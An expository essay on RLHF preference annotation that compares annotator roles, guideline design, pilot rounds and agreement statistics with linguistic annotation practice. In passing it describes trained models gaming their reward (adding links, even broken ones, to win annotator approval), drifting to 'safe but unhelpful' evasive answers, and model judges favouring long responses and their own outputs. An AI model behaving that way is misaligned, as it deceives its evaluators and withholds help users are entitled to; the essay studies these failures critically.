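Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, starts instead by asking whether an annotator's judgement gives a developer any reason to change the model when the two disagree about a response.

How a developer should treat annotators' disagreement depends on the annotators' role. If the role is *extension*, they stand in for a developer who lacks the time to label everything, and the developer can overrule them. If the role is *evidence*, their disagreement gives the developer a reason to reconsider, because they may know something the developer doesn't, either about a fact or about what a community thinks. If the role is *authority*, they belong to a group with the standing to decide, like a small legislature, and the developer has a reason to comply even while thinking them wrong. Coyne argues that annotators can have this standing only if the group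 is random or representative and, probably, only if the developer has consented to it.

Prescriptive annotation suits extension well. Descriptive annotation could serve either as evidence of what annotators think or as a way for them to decide how a model should behave, and Röttger and colleagues' distinction doesn't separate these two uses. PRISM, for instance, records what 1,500 people thought of various responses, but it doesn't settle whether a developer should do what most of them wanted.

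Coyne works out what each role implies for the design of a project:

| | Extension | Evidence about facts | Evidence about opinion | Authority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selection | People who choose as the designers would | People with relevant knowledge | A representative sample, or people who know the community well | A random, representative sample |
| Typical question | Which response fits company policy? | Given what you know, is this true? | Would most people find this offensive? | Should the system be able to produce this? |
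| Validation | Designers' gold labels, or agreement between annotators | Agreement between annotators | Neither gold labels nor agreement | Neither gold labels nor agreement |
| Aggregation | Usually a single answer | Usually a single answer | The share of people on each side | Whatever is fair, with majority rule as a starting point |

Inter-annotator agreement, the usual check in linguistic annotation, is a suitable test of quality in only two of the four columns.

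A user mentions a headache, and the two responses are "Take an aspirin" and "See a doctor". *AI Alignment at Your Discretion* (Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues, 2025) uses this pair to illustrate a conflict of principles, since the first is more helpful and the second refers the user to an expert. Suppose 100 annotators say which response is more harmful, and 60 choose the aspirin.

Under extension, the correct label depends on the developer's policy on medical advice. If the policy allows advice about common medicines, the 60 are wrong, the developer can reverse the label, and the instructions probably need work. As evidence about facts, the votes help the developer judge whether people who follow such advice come to harm. One pharmacist may then deserve more weight than the other 99 annotators, and a majority is informative only if its members tend to be right and judge independently. As evidence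 about opinion, the votes show how common each view is, assuming a representative sample, and recording only "the aspirin is more harmful" would lose the 60% figure. Under authority, the vote can decide how the model should respond, so even a developer who was sure that aspirin is safe would have a reason to train the model to recommend a doctor.

A Bradley–Terry reward model trained on all 100 labels would learn a reward gap of about 0.4 between the two responses in each of these cases. Any difference between the roles must come from how the project picks its annotators, words its question and processes the answers.

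Coyne thinks the authority and evidence roles can be combined, as they are in a jury. People obey a jury partly because it tends to get things right and partly because of how its members were chosen. Extension and authority cannot be combined, because picking annotators who agree with the designers destroys the independence that authority requires. Extension and evidence usually conflict too, except when designers want annotators to track something beyond the designers' own opinions, such as real harm to users. Designers should then select people who are good at tracking it.

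### Do existing datasets mix the roles?

Coyne finds all three roles in published work and argues that many projects combine them incoherently. InstructGPT mainly illustrates extension, since OpenAI's researchers wrote that they were aligning the model to their own preferences. But they also tested whether applicants could spot sensitive speech and asked applicants which cultural groups' sensitivities they felt able to judge, which Coyne reads as a search for independent evidence. HH-RLHF mainly illustrates evidence, since Anthropic let workers interpret "helpful" and "harmful" for themselves. But Anthropic's researchers also discussed hard cases with workers on Slack, which would have mixed the researchers' views into the workers' judgements. Coyne adds that vague instructions leave annotators unsure whose standard to use, and that this may partly explain low agreement.

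The original papers support some of this. OpenAI's test of sensitive speech is a poor example because it scored applicants by their agreement with the researchers' own labels, as extension requires. The question about cultural groups is a better example, but it could fall under Coyne's own exception because Ouyang and colleagues wanted annotators who were sensitive to the preferences of different groups.

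Coyne's example of a vague instruction is the sentence in which OpenAI tells annotators to check that outputs are helpful, truthful and harmless. The published excerpt goes on to define all three words, with examples and rules for weighing one against another. These instructions mostly set out the researchers' standard, but for borderline cases OpenAI asks annotators which output they would rather receive from an assistant themselves, which is a personal preference. OpenAI wrote the instructions for the final evaluation, not for the training data. Agreement among InstructGPT's training annotators was not especially low. They agreed with each other 73% of the time, about as often as OpenAI's researchers had agreed among themselves when comparing summaries.

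Coyne quotes only part of a passage that is a stronger example of mixing. In the full passage, Ouyang and colleagues say that they are aligning the model to the annotators' preferences, then mention their own, and then add those of OpenAI's customers. The researchers were open about this, but a user of the data can't tell which of these standards decided a particular label.

For HH-RLHF, the written instructions matter more than the Slack channel. Some give workers facts, such as that the model had no internet access, which should help them report their own view better. Others set policy, such as the rule that the assistant must always be polite and must refuse highly inappropriate requests. So to some extent, Anthropic asked workers both to report their own view and to apply a standard. However, its stated aim was to test training methods rather than to define helpfulness, and for that purpose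 it may not matter much whose idea of helpfulness the labels reflect. It matters more when other researchers reuse the labels to make a model helpful or safe.

There is little evidence so far that mixing roles makes models worse. Annotators preferred the largest InstructGPT model's outputs to GPT-3's 85% of the time, and people who had produced none of the training data did so at about the same rate. Coyne leaves open how many of RLHF's problems come from confused roles.

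### Whether a preference has a correct answer

The most serious argument against borrowing linguistic standards is that they assume a kind of correctness that preferences may lack. In "she hit the man with the umbrella", either person may have the umbrella. Once the reader knows who has it, a grammatical scheme usually allows one correct parse. If the scheme has a gap, its designers can fill it by convention. OntoNotes put "drive a nail" in the sense group for forcing something into position, and choosing the other group would have changed little as long as everyone followed the rule.

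It is much less clear that a condolence letter should be warm rather than restrained. A project could choose one by convention, but that choice would affect how a model writes to everyone who asks for such a letter. Röttger and colleagues' experiment adds to this concern, because detailed guidelines produced 94% agreement on a question that, in their view, has no single objective answer. A preference project could get equally high agreement on an arbitrary standard and mistake that agreement for quality.

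Annotators given general principles still have to use judgment. *Principles Do Not Apply Themselves* (2026) points out that before choosing a response, an annotator has to interpret the request, work out which principles apply, and decide which takes priority if they conflict. "Avoid harm," for example, does not specify how much helpfulness to give up for a small reduction in risk.

However, computational linguists disagree about how often even linguistic labels have one right answer. Annotators disagree about parts of speech, and *Unpacking the Eye of the Beholder* (2026) describes the boundary between tasks with and without a single truth as poorly defined. Researchers known as perspectivists hold that disagreement is often information about the text or its readers, a position Basile, Cabitza and colleagues (2021) set out in *Toward a Perspectivist Turn in Ground Truthing for Predictive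 Computing*. *The Perspectivist Paradigm Shift* (2024) summarises their argument that the usual methods fail when annotators often disagree in ways worth capturing, and that combined labels can misrepresent a population even if the annotators are diverse.

Wan, Wang and colleagues (2025) argue in *From Noise to Nuance* that annotation should borrow from qualitative social science, where researchers treat disagreement as something to interpret. They propose asking annotators to explain their labels, add their own labels, and describe the experiences and values behind their choices. This is a position paper, and its RLHF case study illustrates these proposals but does not test them.

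Perspectivists don't have to treat every disagreement as meaningful. *Unpacking the Eye of the Beholder* separates disagreement that a better design would remove, such as confusion over a badly worded guideline, from disagreement that comes from who the annotators are, and notes that many items contain both. A descriptive project therefore still needs clear questions. The argument from correctness is strong against forcing every preference into one gold label, but linguistics also has methods for keeping disagreement in the data.

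### Splitting a preference into parts

A single preference label usually combines several judgements. Someone comparing two explanations of a tax form judges whether the figures are right, whether each response answers the question, and whether it sounds condescending. A second person can check the figures against the tax rules and can usually check whether the question was answered, but two careful people may never agree about tone. If annotators judge these things separately, a project can use gold labels and expert review for the judgements that have a correct answer, without treating the others as if they had one.

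Coyne recommends splitting and would give each part its own role. Judging whether a dosage is correct requires evidence about facts, while judging whether repeating a word from a popular song is offensive requires evidence about opinion. The choice between an excited and a neutral tone belongs mostly to the company, since its product and reputation are involved. Coyne would have a representative group decide political controversies, such as whether a model should state who won the 2020 US election or decline to answer. This last assignment is the most debatable, because Coyne accepts that the question of who won has a factual answer, and a representative group might still vote for the model to decline.

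UltraFeedback, HelpSteer2 and PKU-SafeRLHF already collect separate judgements, but generally from the same annotators. Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI first asked whether an output was "potentially harmful", but found that this required too much speculation about how people would use the output. They split the question into narrower ones, such as whether the output contained violent content or denigrated a protected group.

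Splitting can also show where annotators use their own discretion. Buyl and colleagues distinguish cases where all the principles favour one response, cases where they conflict, and cases where none favours either. If a user needs the emergency number, "911" beats "You should call the emergency telephone number" on every principle, so the annotator has nothing to decide. Most projects don't record which kind of case a label came from. *Let Guidelines Guide You* (2024) proposes that annotators note which guidelines they relied on for each item. A preference project that did this could separate the labels its standard determined from those annotators decided for themselves.

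However, there is experimental evidence that splitting can change the result. In *Judging facts, judging norms*, Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues (2023) invented a dress code, a school meal policy, a pet code for apartment buildings and a policy for online comments. For each, they collected judgements of 2,000 images or texts. One group of crowdworkers said whether each of three features was present, such as high sugar content in a meal, and the researchers counted any "yes" as a violation. Another group read the rule and judged whether the item broke it. The results should logically match, but the feature questions produced more violations. The average difference was under 8 percentage points for clothing and comments and between 15 and 20 for meals and pets.

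Telling the first group about the setting did not remove the difference. Balagopalan and colleagues suggest that people give the benefit of the doubt when judging a violation. Models trained on the assembled labels were worse at predicting the direct judgements, by about as much as if 20 to 40% of the training labels had been corrupted. That comparison treats the direct judgements as correct, which is reasonable if the goal is to reproduce them. The experiment also used single items, whereas annotators comparing a preference pair might overreport a feature equally in both responses and leave the ranking unchanged. Still, a project that assembles "harmful" from a checklist should compare the result with direct judgements of harm on at least a sample of pairs.

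A project must also combine the separate judgements into one reward, so somebody has to decide how much extra accuracy justifies a colder tone. UltraFeedback's researchers decided this by averaging the scores, while PKU-SafeRLHF's annotators could weigh the qualities differently for each pair when making their overall choice. Coyne concedes that splitting the judgements doesn't solve this problem, and that a project must ask again whether the designers, the evidence or a representative group should decide.

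## Writing guidelines and testing them before annotation begins

Once a project has chosen the standard its annotators should apply, it has to write that standard down clearly enough for a stranger to apply it. Linguists' manuals for this are long. The Penn Treebank is a corpus of American English that annotators at the University of Pennsylvania labelled for grammar, and its manual for marking sentence structure is more than 200 pages long. The excerpt that OpenAI published from its InstructGPT instructions fits on one page. Length alone proves little, since many of the Treebank manual's pages cover matters such as punctuation and dates. But linguists' manuals also contain several components that preference instructions often lack.

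### The parts of a linguistic manual

*Part-of-Speech Tagging Guidelines for the Penn Treebank Project* (Santorini, 1990) explains how to mark every word as a noun, adjective, adverb and so on. The manual opens with definitions, but most annotators already know what an adjective is. They have trouble with particular words in particular sentences, so Santorini spends most of the manual on pairs of categories that people confuse and on an alphabetical list of awkward words.

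Each confusing pair has tests, and most involve changing the sentence to see whether it still sounds right. For example, "surprised" can be an adjective or a verb form. It is an adjective if "very" fits in front of it, and a verb form if a phrase with "by" can follow it. "He was very surprised by her remarks" passes both tests, so Santorini specifies that the "very" test takes priority. Some tests only count when the result is positive. The noun "breakdown" shows that "down" belongs to the verb in "break down", but the lack of a noun "passout" doesn't show that "out" is separate from the verb in "pass out".

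Some sentences don't contain enough information for any test to determine the right label. "The Duchess was entertaining last night" could mean that she had guests or that she was good company. Santorini tells annotators to record both labels with a slash between them, because forcing a choice would risk inconsistency. The 1990 manual was already the third revision, and she also asks annotators to report any question it doesn't cover so that the next version can include the answer.

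The revisions continued for years. The project needed new policies when it took on recorded telephone conversations. The Linguistic Data Consortium's release includes addenda explaining those policies and a file listing changed labels. A later addendum for biomedical text, also from the consortium, covers details as small as how to mark a score written "1-2" and how to analyse "take hostage".

An "unclear" option has limited use because annotators often overlook ambiguities. *Bracketing Guidelines for Treebank II Style* (Bies, Ferguson and colleagues, 1995) gave annotators a marker for phrases that could attach to more than one part of a sentence. If the choice made no difference to the meaning, a default rule decided it. Otherwise annotators could use the marker, but they did so only about 40 times in the *Wall Street Journal* portion of the corpus. Ambiguities are slow to find, and people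 reading in context usually notice only one meaning. A "flag for review" button in a preference project has the same weakness, because annotators will not flag errors they miss.

Bies and colleagues also report in their manual where their rules failed, so people who use the data can know about the inconsistencies. In sentences like "Several ridiculous projects continue, including the New International Economic Order", annotators were supposed to leave the "including" phrase where it stands, without linking it back to "projects". They found this counter-intuitive and broke the rule in more than a third of such sentences.

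### How OntoNotes revised its word senses

*Criteria for the Manual Grouping of Verb Senses* (Duffield, Hwang and colleagues, 2007) describes how individual verbs fared in OntoNotes' 50-sentence tests, where the target was 90% agreement. The linguists first grouped the senses of "split" by whether the splitting produced incomplete portions of a whole or smaller, complete units. Annotators agreed on only 42% of the sentences. The linguists then regrouped the senses by the grammatical contrast between "she split the log" and "the log split", and agreement rose to 95%.

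Annotators could sometimes handle many choices. "Kill" had nine sense groups and reached 94% in its first test, because the groups matched distinctions that annotators already made. "Roll" was harder because the linguists tried to separate the manner of rolling from movement along a path, and annotators kept confusing "the baby rolled over" with "she rolled over to the wall". After two failed rounds, the linguists merged the senses. They also found that technical labels such as "stative" confused annotators without training in linguistic theory, so they mostly explained such ideas in ordinary prose.

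By 2007 they had regrouped 307 of the 740 most frequent verbs to some extent. The first attempt therefore needed more work for about two verbs in five, even though trained linguists had made it using dictionaries and earlier research. After a revision, different annotators did the retest, which is sensible because people who remember the first version may read its distinctions into the second.

The test for 90% agreement was imprecise. If two annotators agree on 45 of 50 sentences, their long-run agreement rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 79% to 96%. Repeated tests also make a poor scheme more likely to pass by luck. The team was somewhat flexible about the threshold and accepted 85% after a revision. Some common verbs never reached 85%, and an adjudicator had to settle their labels carefully.

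### What published preference instructions contain

OpenAI's instructions for InstructGPT's final evaluation include several of these parts on a single page. They define "helpful", "truthful" and "harmless" and give examples of each. A helpful output answers the question the user meant to ask and does not assume that "football" means the American game. If a user asks why Hillary Clinton went to jail, a truthful output corrects the premise.

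The instructions also contain a rule for when helpfulness conflicts with truthfulness or harmlessness. Annotators should usually rank the more truthful and harmless output first. They should prefer a more helpful output only if it is much more helpful and only slightly less truthful or harmless, and the task is not in a high-stakes area such as medical or legal advice. They can declare a tie, and in borderline cases they should ask themselves which output they would rather receive.

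However, there are no examples of "much" or "slightly". Every example concerns a single output, so none shows which of two outputs is better and why. A Treebank annotator who hesitates between two labels, by contrast, can look up that exact pair. OpenAI amended its instructions when they proved confusing, but its paper does not list the changes.

A companion set of instructions, for judging toxic text, contains the kind of mistake that careful testing can catch. It tells annotators to rate from 0 to 2 how naturally an output continues the prompt, but then defines the scale as 1 to 7. Later it gives 2 as the score for a plausible output, though 2 is near the bottom of the 1-to-7 scale. The designers probably changed the scale and missed two references to the old one.

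More recent instructions can be less detailed. *Robust Preference Alignment via Directional Neighborhood Consensus* (2025) reproduces the instructions for its human evaluation, which paid crowdworkers one cent per comparison. The instructions define helpfulness and "verbosity", which here means that the length suits the question. When the two conflicted, workers had to balance them using the vector (0.7071, 0.7071). This weights the criteria equally, but workers have no unit for measuring either, so it is hard to see how they could use the vector except by forming a general impression.

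Zhao (2026), in *From "Labels" to Supervision Engineering*, a lecture at Brandeis University, contrasts "Rate which response is better" with a more explicit instruction. Under the second, annotators put factual accuracy first, a direct answer second and concision third. They choose the shorter response if both are equally accurate, and flag the pair if they are unsure about a fact. This instruction is much clearer, but it contradicts itself when both responses are accurate and only the longer one answers the question. Annotators would then choose the longer response by the ranking and the shorter one by the tie-break.

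| Part | Penn Treebank manuals | InstructGPT evaluation instructions (2022) | Zhao's classroom instruction (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Definitions | Every label, with examples | Three qualities, with examples | Qualities named but not defined |
| Tests | Changes to the sentence | "Which would you rather receive?" | None |
| Order in a conflict | Stated for particular pairs of labels | General priority with a three-part exception | Three ranked priorities |
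| Borderline examples | Many, arranged by confusing pair and by word | Examples of single outputs | None |
| Option for unclear cases | Two labels with a slash | Ties | Flag for review |
| Record of rulings | Revisions, addenda and lists of changes | Revised, without a published list | A general recommendation to record rubric versions |

Some preference projects give fuller instructions. PKU-SafeRLHF's handbook, for example, had ordered criteria, examples and a way to withdraw unsuitable items. Still, tests and published rulings seem to be what preference instructions most often lack. This is understandable, because the Treebank has 36 parts of speech and a limited number of pairs that people confuse, whereas two chatbot responses can differ in any number of ways. There is also no test for helpfulness equivalent to inserting "very". But projects can write tests for some differences, especially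 those with practical consequences.

### A tenant's deposit

Suppose a tenant says her landlord has kept most of her deposit and asks how to get it back. Where she lives, tenants have 15 days to object in writing. Response A sympathises, explains what landlords may deduct and drafts a polite letter, but says she has 30 days to send it. Response B is curt but correctly tells her to object in writing within 15 days, keep a copy, and go to small claims court if the landlord refuses.

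Three annotators choose the more helpful response. One looks up the deadline and picks B. Another doesn't look it up and picks A because of the letter. The third looks it up and still picks A, reasoning that a tenant with a finished letter will send it tonight, while with B she would have to write her own. A majority vote records A as better. If the project collects only one label per pair, the result depends on which annotator gets the pair.

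The two annotators who chose A did so for different reasons, which call for different changes to the instructions. One lacked a fact, so the instructions should require a check and supply a reliable source. The other had the facts but weighed them differently, so the instructions should specify which consideration takes priority. A sentence of explanation from each annotator would distinguish these problems, which an agreement figure would not do.

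A revised rule might read:

1. Look up every deadline, amount and legal requirement. An error is serious if a user who relied on it could lose money or a legal right.
2. If only one response contains a serious error, choose the other.
3. Otherwise, choose the response that gives the user more of the steps they need.
4. If they are still level, choose the kinder one.
5. If you can't check a fact within ten minutes, or the answer depends on something the user hasn't said, mark the pair "unclear" and explain why.

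B now wins at step 2. If the tenant had not said where she lives, the annotators could not tell which deadline was right, and step 5 would apply.

Then a new pair arrives for the same question. Response C gives the right deadline, drafts the letter and names the right court, but wrongly says that the court refunds its $50 filing fee if the tenant loses. Response D says that deposit rules vary and recommends a lawyer. She could lose $50 by relying on C, so its error is serious. D has no errors because it contains almost no information. The rule therefore selects D, although a tenant who reads D may miss the deadline and lose all the money the landlord kept.

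Applying the rule to thousands of pairs like this one would teach a model to avoid saying anything annotators could check. Zhao lists "safe but unhelpful" models among the known failures of this kind of training and attributes them partly to incomplete instructions. The published instructions also work poorly on this pair. Zhao's put accuracy first, which favours D. InstructGPT's default also favours D, because its exception for much more helpful outputs does not apply to legal advice. But OpenAI's test for borderline cases is which output people would rather receive, and most would rather receive C.

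The project could add a ruling: "Leaving out a deadline the user needs is a serious error. If both responses contain serious errors, choose the one whose errors would harm the user less." Annotators would then choose C, but they would have to estimate harm, which brings back some of the judgement that the first revision removed. The log should keep the pair and the reason with the ruling, so that an annotator who sees a similar pair about a tax form can tell how the ruling applies.

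### Pilot rounds and training

A pilot for the deposit rule should include pairs like C and D, chosen because the rule may fail on them. A small random sample of chatbot conversations might contain no such pairs. Klie and colleagues treat pilots as the first rounds of a cycle that lasts for the whole project. After each batch, the team checks the labels and, if necessary, retrains annotators, clarifies the guidelines or returns the batch for correction. Changes take effect between batches, which helps keep the labels consistent with the instructions. Batches can grow once the process is stable. Zhao assumes that the first rubric is always wrong and tells students to plan for at least two revisions.

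A pilot can test a working method as well as a set of instructions. *Building a Large Annotated Corpus of English* (Marcus, 1993) describes an experiment from the start of the Treebank project. Four annotators with graduate training in linguistics practised for 21 hours, then labelled some texts from scratch and corrected a program's labels on others.

| | From scratch | Correcting the program |
|---|---|---|
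| Time per 1,000 words | 44 minutes | 20 minutes |
| Disagreement between annotators | 7.2% | 4.1% |
| Disagreement with a carefully checked version | 5.4% | 4.0% |

Correcting was faster and more consistent. Annotators who start from the same suggestions will naturally agree more, but the last row suggests that they were not simply accepting the program's mistakes. This evidence is not fully independent, because the program had learned from the same corpus on which the checked version was based. Preference projects that show annotators a model's suggestions, as PKU-SafeRLHF did, could run the same comparison with a reference set that experts labelled without seeing the suggestions.

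The experiment also exposed a gap in the guidelines, which had no rule for a symbol that stood in for chemical and other formulas. The symbol appeared many times in one text, and each annotator decided independently how to handle it. Without that text, average disagreement among the correctors fell from 4.1% to 3.5%. A noticeable share of the disagreement among these experienced linguists therefore came from a point that one sentence in the manual could have settled.

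Training takes time even with a good manual. Marcus reports that new annotators needed almost a month, at 15 hours a week, to learn to label parts of speech, and that those who marked sentence structure were still getting substantially faster after two months. Early labels may be worse as a result. *Part-of-Speech Tagging from 97% to 100%* mentions an informal impression that the first two sections of the Treebank are considerably less accurate than the rest, perhaps because annotators were still getting used to the task. Buyers of preference data also seem to expect worse early labels, since they discard more of the first batches than of later ones.

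Annotators can find an instruction clear and still understand it differently, so it isn't enough to ask them whether they understand it. When OpenAI surveyed its InstructGPT annotators, all 19 who replied said it was clear what they were supposed to do, but the annotators who labeled the training data agreed with each other only 73% of the time. Fewer than half the team answered the survey, and some of the disagreement may reflect real differences of opinion. Training does not always help, since psychiatrists who used a calibrated rubric still disagreed with each other.

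### Constitutions, specifications and rubrics

A model that labels preference pairs also needs instructions. In *Preference Annotation and RLHF in Practice*, Zhao (2026) describes Constitutional AI as a shift from labelling outputs to defining principles. Anthropic's original constitution had 16 principles, several of them worded like questions to an annotator, such as which response is "least racist, sexist, or socially biased" or which "sounds most similar to what a peaceful, ethical person would say". In the version Zhao teaches, a model drafts a response, criticises the draft against a principle and rewrites it. The rewrite becomes the chosen response in a preference pair, with the draft as the rejected one.

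A model specification is a longer document that sets out how a developer's models should behave and what takes priority in a conflict. Developers can give the relevant passages to a model that grades responses. Rubrics are narrower and may cover one type of task or a single prompt. Skywork-Reward-V2 tested guidelines specific to each item.

These documents vary in how much they leave to the reader's judgement. A one-sentence principle is closer to a short definition than to a Treebank manual. None of the five principles that Zhao quotes mentions accuracy, so a model that applied them to the tenant's question could reasonably prefer the warm response with the wrong deadline. The principle about a peaceful, ethical person might even support that choice. A specification with ranked priorities would probably work better, but only if it covered cases like the evasive Response D.

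Models also differ from people, and from each other, in how they apply the same text. Buyl and colleagues measured this on safety datasets in their 2025 paper on annotators' discretion, and found that models trained on the data developed their own ways of interpreting and applying the principles. This may be because, as *Principles Do Not Apply Themselves* argues, somebody has to interpret a principle before applying it to a case. Two models can interpret a principle differently even if both would repeat it word for word.

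Two annotators can match a third equally often while making different mistakes, and an average agreement rate can hide such differences. Zhao cites AlpacaFarm, a 2023 system that used models to imitate human annotators. The models agreed with people 65% of the time, about as often as people agreed with each other (66%). But Zhao notes that model judges tend to prefer longer responses and their own outputs.

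Guidelines are easier to pilot with model annotators than with people. A team can give several models the same guidelines and awkward pairs, compare their choices and reasons, and revise the guidelines where the models disagree. Once the wording is settled, the team can relabel the whole dataset, whereas OntoNotes needed people to annotate each revised verb again. The "unclear" option is still worth including, because a model that must choose A or B will pick one even when the answer is unclear. If all the models agree, the guidelines may be clear, or the models may have learned the same habits from similar training data. Human labels on some of the pairs would help show which.

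### Rules that replace judgement with surface cues

Detailed rules may raise agreement only because they replace a difficult judgement with an easier one. This may explain why agreement on "split" rose from 42% to 95% after annotators stopped asking what kind of pieces a split had produced and looked at a grammatical pattern instead. Santorini makes this a general policy, defining parts of speech by how words combine with other words rather than by what they mean. For example, "linguistics" is singular because people say "linguistics is", even though the word ends in "s".

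Grammar annotation often aims to record the visible pattern itself, whereas in preference annotation the visible pattern is usually only a sign of what the project wants to record. In a 2023 guide to writing annotation guidelines, Yan recommends replacing "Is this adult content?" with the more objective "Is this nudity?" Annotators would probably agree more often on the second question, but their answers could misclassify a medical diagram that contains nudity or an explicit story that contains none.

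Training makes the problem worse. A cue that is good enough for labelling a fixed corpus may be a poor guide for training a model, because the model changes to suit its reward. If annotators reward responses with links, the model can learn to add links without doing better research. HH-RLHF's workers often did reward links, including broken ones.

But annotators can also rely on surface cues when instructions are vague. Zhao suggests that annotators who cannot assess correctness use length as a sign of thoroughness. In the deposit example, "choose the more helpful response" let an annotator decide based on tone and presentation, while the detailed rule required everyone to look up the deadline. A detailed rule can direct attention to something less obvious than surface cues, so the amount of detail matters less than what annotators have to check.

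Annotators also keep using their own judgement after they get a rule. The Treebank's annotators kept breaking the rule about "including". Marcus also reports that annotators could not consistently separate phrases that a verb requires from phrases that only add information, so the team stopped making them do it. As with a checklist for harm, a preference team should compare a rule's results on a sample of pairs with the direct judgements of careful people who have not read the rule.

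### Who chooses the values

A largely correct objection to detailed rules is that they also let whoever writes them choose the values. For example, someone had to decide that the deposit rule would put accuracy above kindness. OpenAI's researchers reversed their priorities between InstructGPT's training data and its final evaluation.

A classroom exercise in Zhao's course shows how the choice of criteria can change which response is preferred. Groups of students write a rubric and then judge two explanations of opportunity cost written for a high school student. One is formal and complete, while the other is short and uses a $15 lunch as its example. Groups will tend to prefer the formal one if they value completeness and the short one if they value concision. Students could therefore agree perfectly within each group even when the groups prefer different explanations.

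But vague instructions leave the choice to the annotators, not the public. OpenAI told its annotators to use their best judgement in difficult trade-offs. Of those who answered its survey, 22% were Filipino, 22% Bangladeshi and 17% American, and about three-quarters were under 35. Users had no more say in choosing these people than in choosing the researchers. Long manuals also leave room for discretion. Yan counted 19 places in Google's guidelines for search raters that call for the rater's own judgement. If the developer publishes a written rule, outsiders at least have something specific to object to.

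Using fewer labels is another way to limit the writer's power. The Treebank's designers cut the 87 basic labels of an older corpus to 36, plus 12 for punctuation and currency symbols. Marcus explains that they mainly dropped distinctions a user could recover from the word itself or the sentence structure. For example, they gave "have" no labels of its own because users can find it by searching for the word.

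A preference project could do something similar by recording the answer to each step of its rule as well as the final choice. For the tenant's question, annotators would note which response contained a serious error, which gave more of the necessary steps and which was kinder. Another developer who cared more about kindness could then reorder the steps and work out new labels without hiring new annotators. This would cost more because annotators would have to answer every question, even when the first had already decided the pair.

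## Measuring agreement and consistency

InstructGPT's annotators agreed with each other 73% of the time. When the Penn Treebank's annotators labelled parts of speech from scratch, they agreed on about 93% of words. The gap is wider once chance is taken into account, because two people who choose between two responses by tossing coins will match half the time, while two people who pick at random from dozens of parts of speech will rarely match. Several measures of agreement correct for chance, and the suitable one depends on the answers annotators could give.

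### Four common measures

Percentage agreement is the number of items on which two annotators gave the same label, divided by the number they both labelled. It is easy to understand, but it includes lucky matches. Cohen's kappa corrects for them:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the observed agreement and p_e is the agreement expected by chance. To find p_e, an analyst multiplies the two annotators' rates of using each label, then adds the products. Suppose one annotator marks 20 of 100 responses as harmful, another marks 30, and they agree on 80 responses. Then p_e is 0.2 × 0.3 + 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.62, and kappa is (0.80 − 0.62) / (1 − 0.62), or about 0.47. Kappa is negative when agreement is worse than chance.

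Kappa treats all disagreements as equally bad, which makes little sense for a five-point scale. Weighted kappa gives each kind of disagreement its own penalty, w:

κ_w = 1 − Σ(w × O) / Σ(w × E)

The sums run over every combination of two labels. O is the share of items that received that combination, and E is the share expected by chance. Analysts often square the distance between the labels, so a one-point difference counts as 1 and a two-point difference counts as 4. Squaring works well for ratings like HelpSteer2's.

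Graded preferences need more care. On a five-point scale from "A much better" through "about the same" to "B much better", two annotators who answer "A slightly better" and "B slightly better" are two points apart. Two who answer "A much better" and "about the same" are also two points apart, but only the first pair disagrees about which response is better. If a project later reduces the grades to a binary choice, it keeps only the direction of each preference, so it should also report how often annotators agreed on direction.

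Krippendorff's alpha compares two averages:

α = 1 − D_o / D_e

D_o is the average difference between labels that annotators gave the same item, and D_e is the average difference between labels drawn at random from the whole dataset. The analyst chooses how to measure the difference between two labels, so alpha can handle categories, ranks and ratings. It also works with any number of annotators and with missing labels, because it uses whatever labels each item has and ignores items with only one.

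| Labels | Suitable measure |
|---|---|
| A or B, with two annotators labelling every item | Percentage agreement and Cohen's kappa |
| A, B or tie | Cohen's kappa if a tie is simply a third answer, weighted kappa if it lies between A and B |
| Graded preferences or ratings | Weighted kappa, plus agreement on direction for preferences |
| Any of these, with many annotators who each label some items | Krippendorff's alpha |

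### Kappa for a choice between two responses

If a project shows the two responses in random order, the better one will come first about half the time. Each annotator will then choose the first response for about half the pairs. Chance agreement is 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.5, and the formula for kappa becomes very simple:

κ = (p − 0.5) / 0.5 = 2p − 1

Corrected for 50% chance agreement, raw agreement of 73% becomes 0.46, and 63% becomes 0.26. A mild bias toward the first response makes little difference. If both annotators choose it 60% of the time, chance agreement rises only to 52%.

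The conversion works only if the labels still record the random order of the responses. Released files often put chosen responses in one column and rejected responses in another. If someone relabels such a file and computes kappa from the columns, the original annotator appears to have chosen the first column every time. Chance agreement then equals observed agreement, and kappa is 0 however good the labels are. Randomly shuffling the two responses within each row before the calculation fixes this.

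Allowing ties also changes kappa. If both annotators choose A for 40% of pairs, B for 40% and a tie for 20%, chance agreement falls to 36%, and 73% agreement gives a kappa of 0.58. InstructGPT's annotators could declare ties, so 0.46 is only an approximation for that project.

### Published figures for preference data

Published agreement figures compare different groups of people. HH-RLHF's 63% compares crowdworkers with Anthropic's researchers, while InstructGPT's 73% compares annotators with each other.

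More recent projects often include models in the comparison. *TaP* (2025), which describes a method for generating preference data automatically, reports that on a sample of 300 prompts, people agreed with each other nearly 80% of the time and language models agreed with each other more than 90% of the time. *Reward-Robust RLHF in LLMs* (2024) compares human labels on 209 pairs with labels that came mainly from GPT-4. Annotators with several rounds of specialised training matched the AI labels on 64% of pairs, and annotators hired from the general public matched them on 44%. There were three possible answers (better, same and worse), so 44% is not far above the one-third that random answers would produce.

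*PrivacyAlign* (2026), a dataset about how AI agents handle private information, reports 78.1% agreement and a kappa of 0.606 for its preferences. The 2p − 1 formula, which assumes 50% chance agreement, would give a kappa of 0.56. The reported kappa implies chance agreement of about 44%, perhaps because annotators had more than two options.

| Dataset or study | Who was compared | Agreement | Kappa |
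|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI summarization (2020) | Researchers with each other | 73% | about 0.46 |
| OpenAI summarization (2020) | Single annotators with researchers | 72% | about 0.44 |
| InstructGPT (2022) | Training annotators with each other | 73% | about 0.46 |
| HH-RLHF (2022) | Crowdworkers with researchers | 63% | about 0.26 |
| AlpacaFarm (2023) | People with each other | 66% | about 0.32 |
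| AlpacaFarm (2023) | Models with people | 65% | about 0.30 |
| *Reward-Robust RLHF in LLMs* | Trained annotators with AI | 64% of three-way labels | about 0.46 |
| *Reward-Robust RLHF in LLMs* | Public annotators with AI | 44% of three-way labels | about 0.16 |
| *TaP* | People with each other | nearly 80% | just under 0.60 |
| *TaP* | Models with each other | over 90% | over 0.80 |
| *PrivacyAlign* | Annotators with each other | 78.1% | 0.606 (published) |

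Except for the last row, the kappas are conversions that assume annotators used all the available answers equally often.

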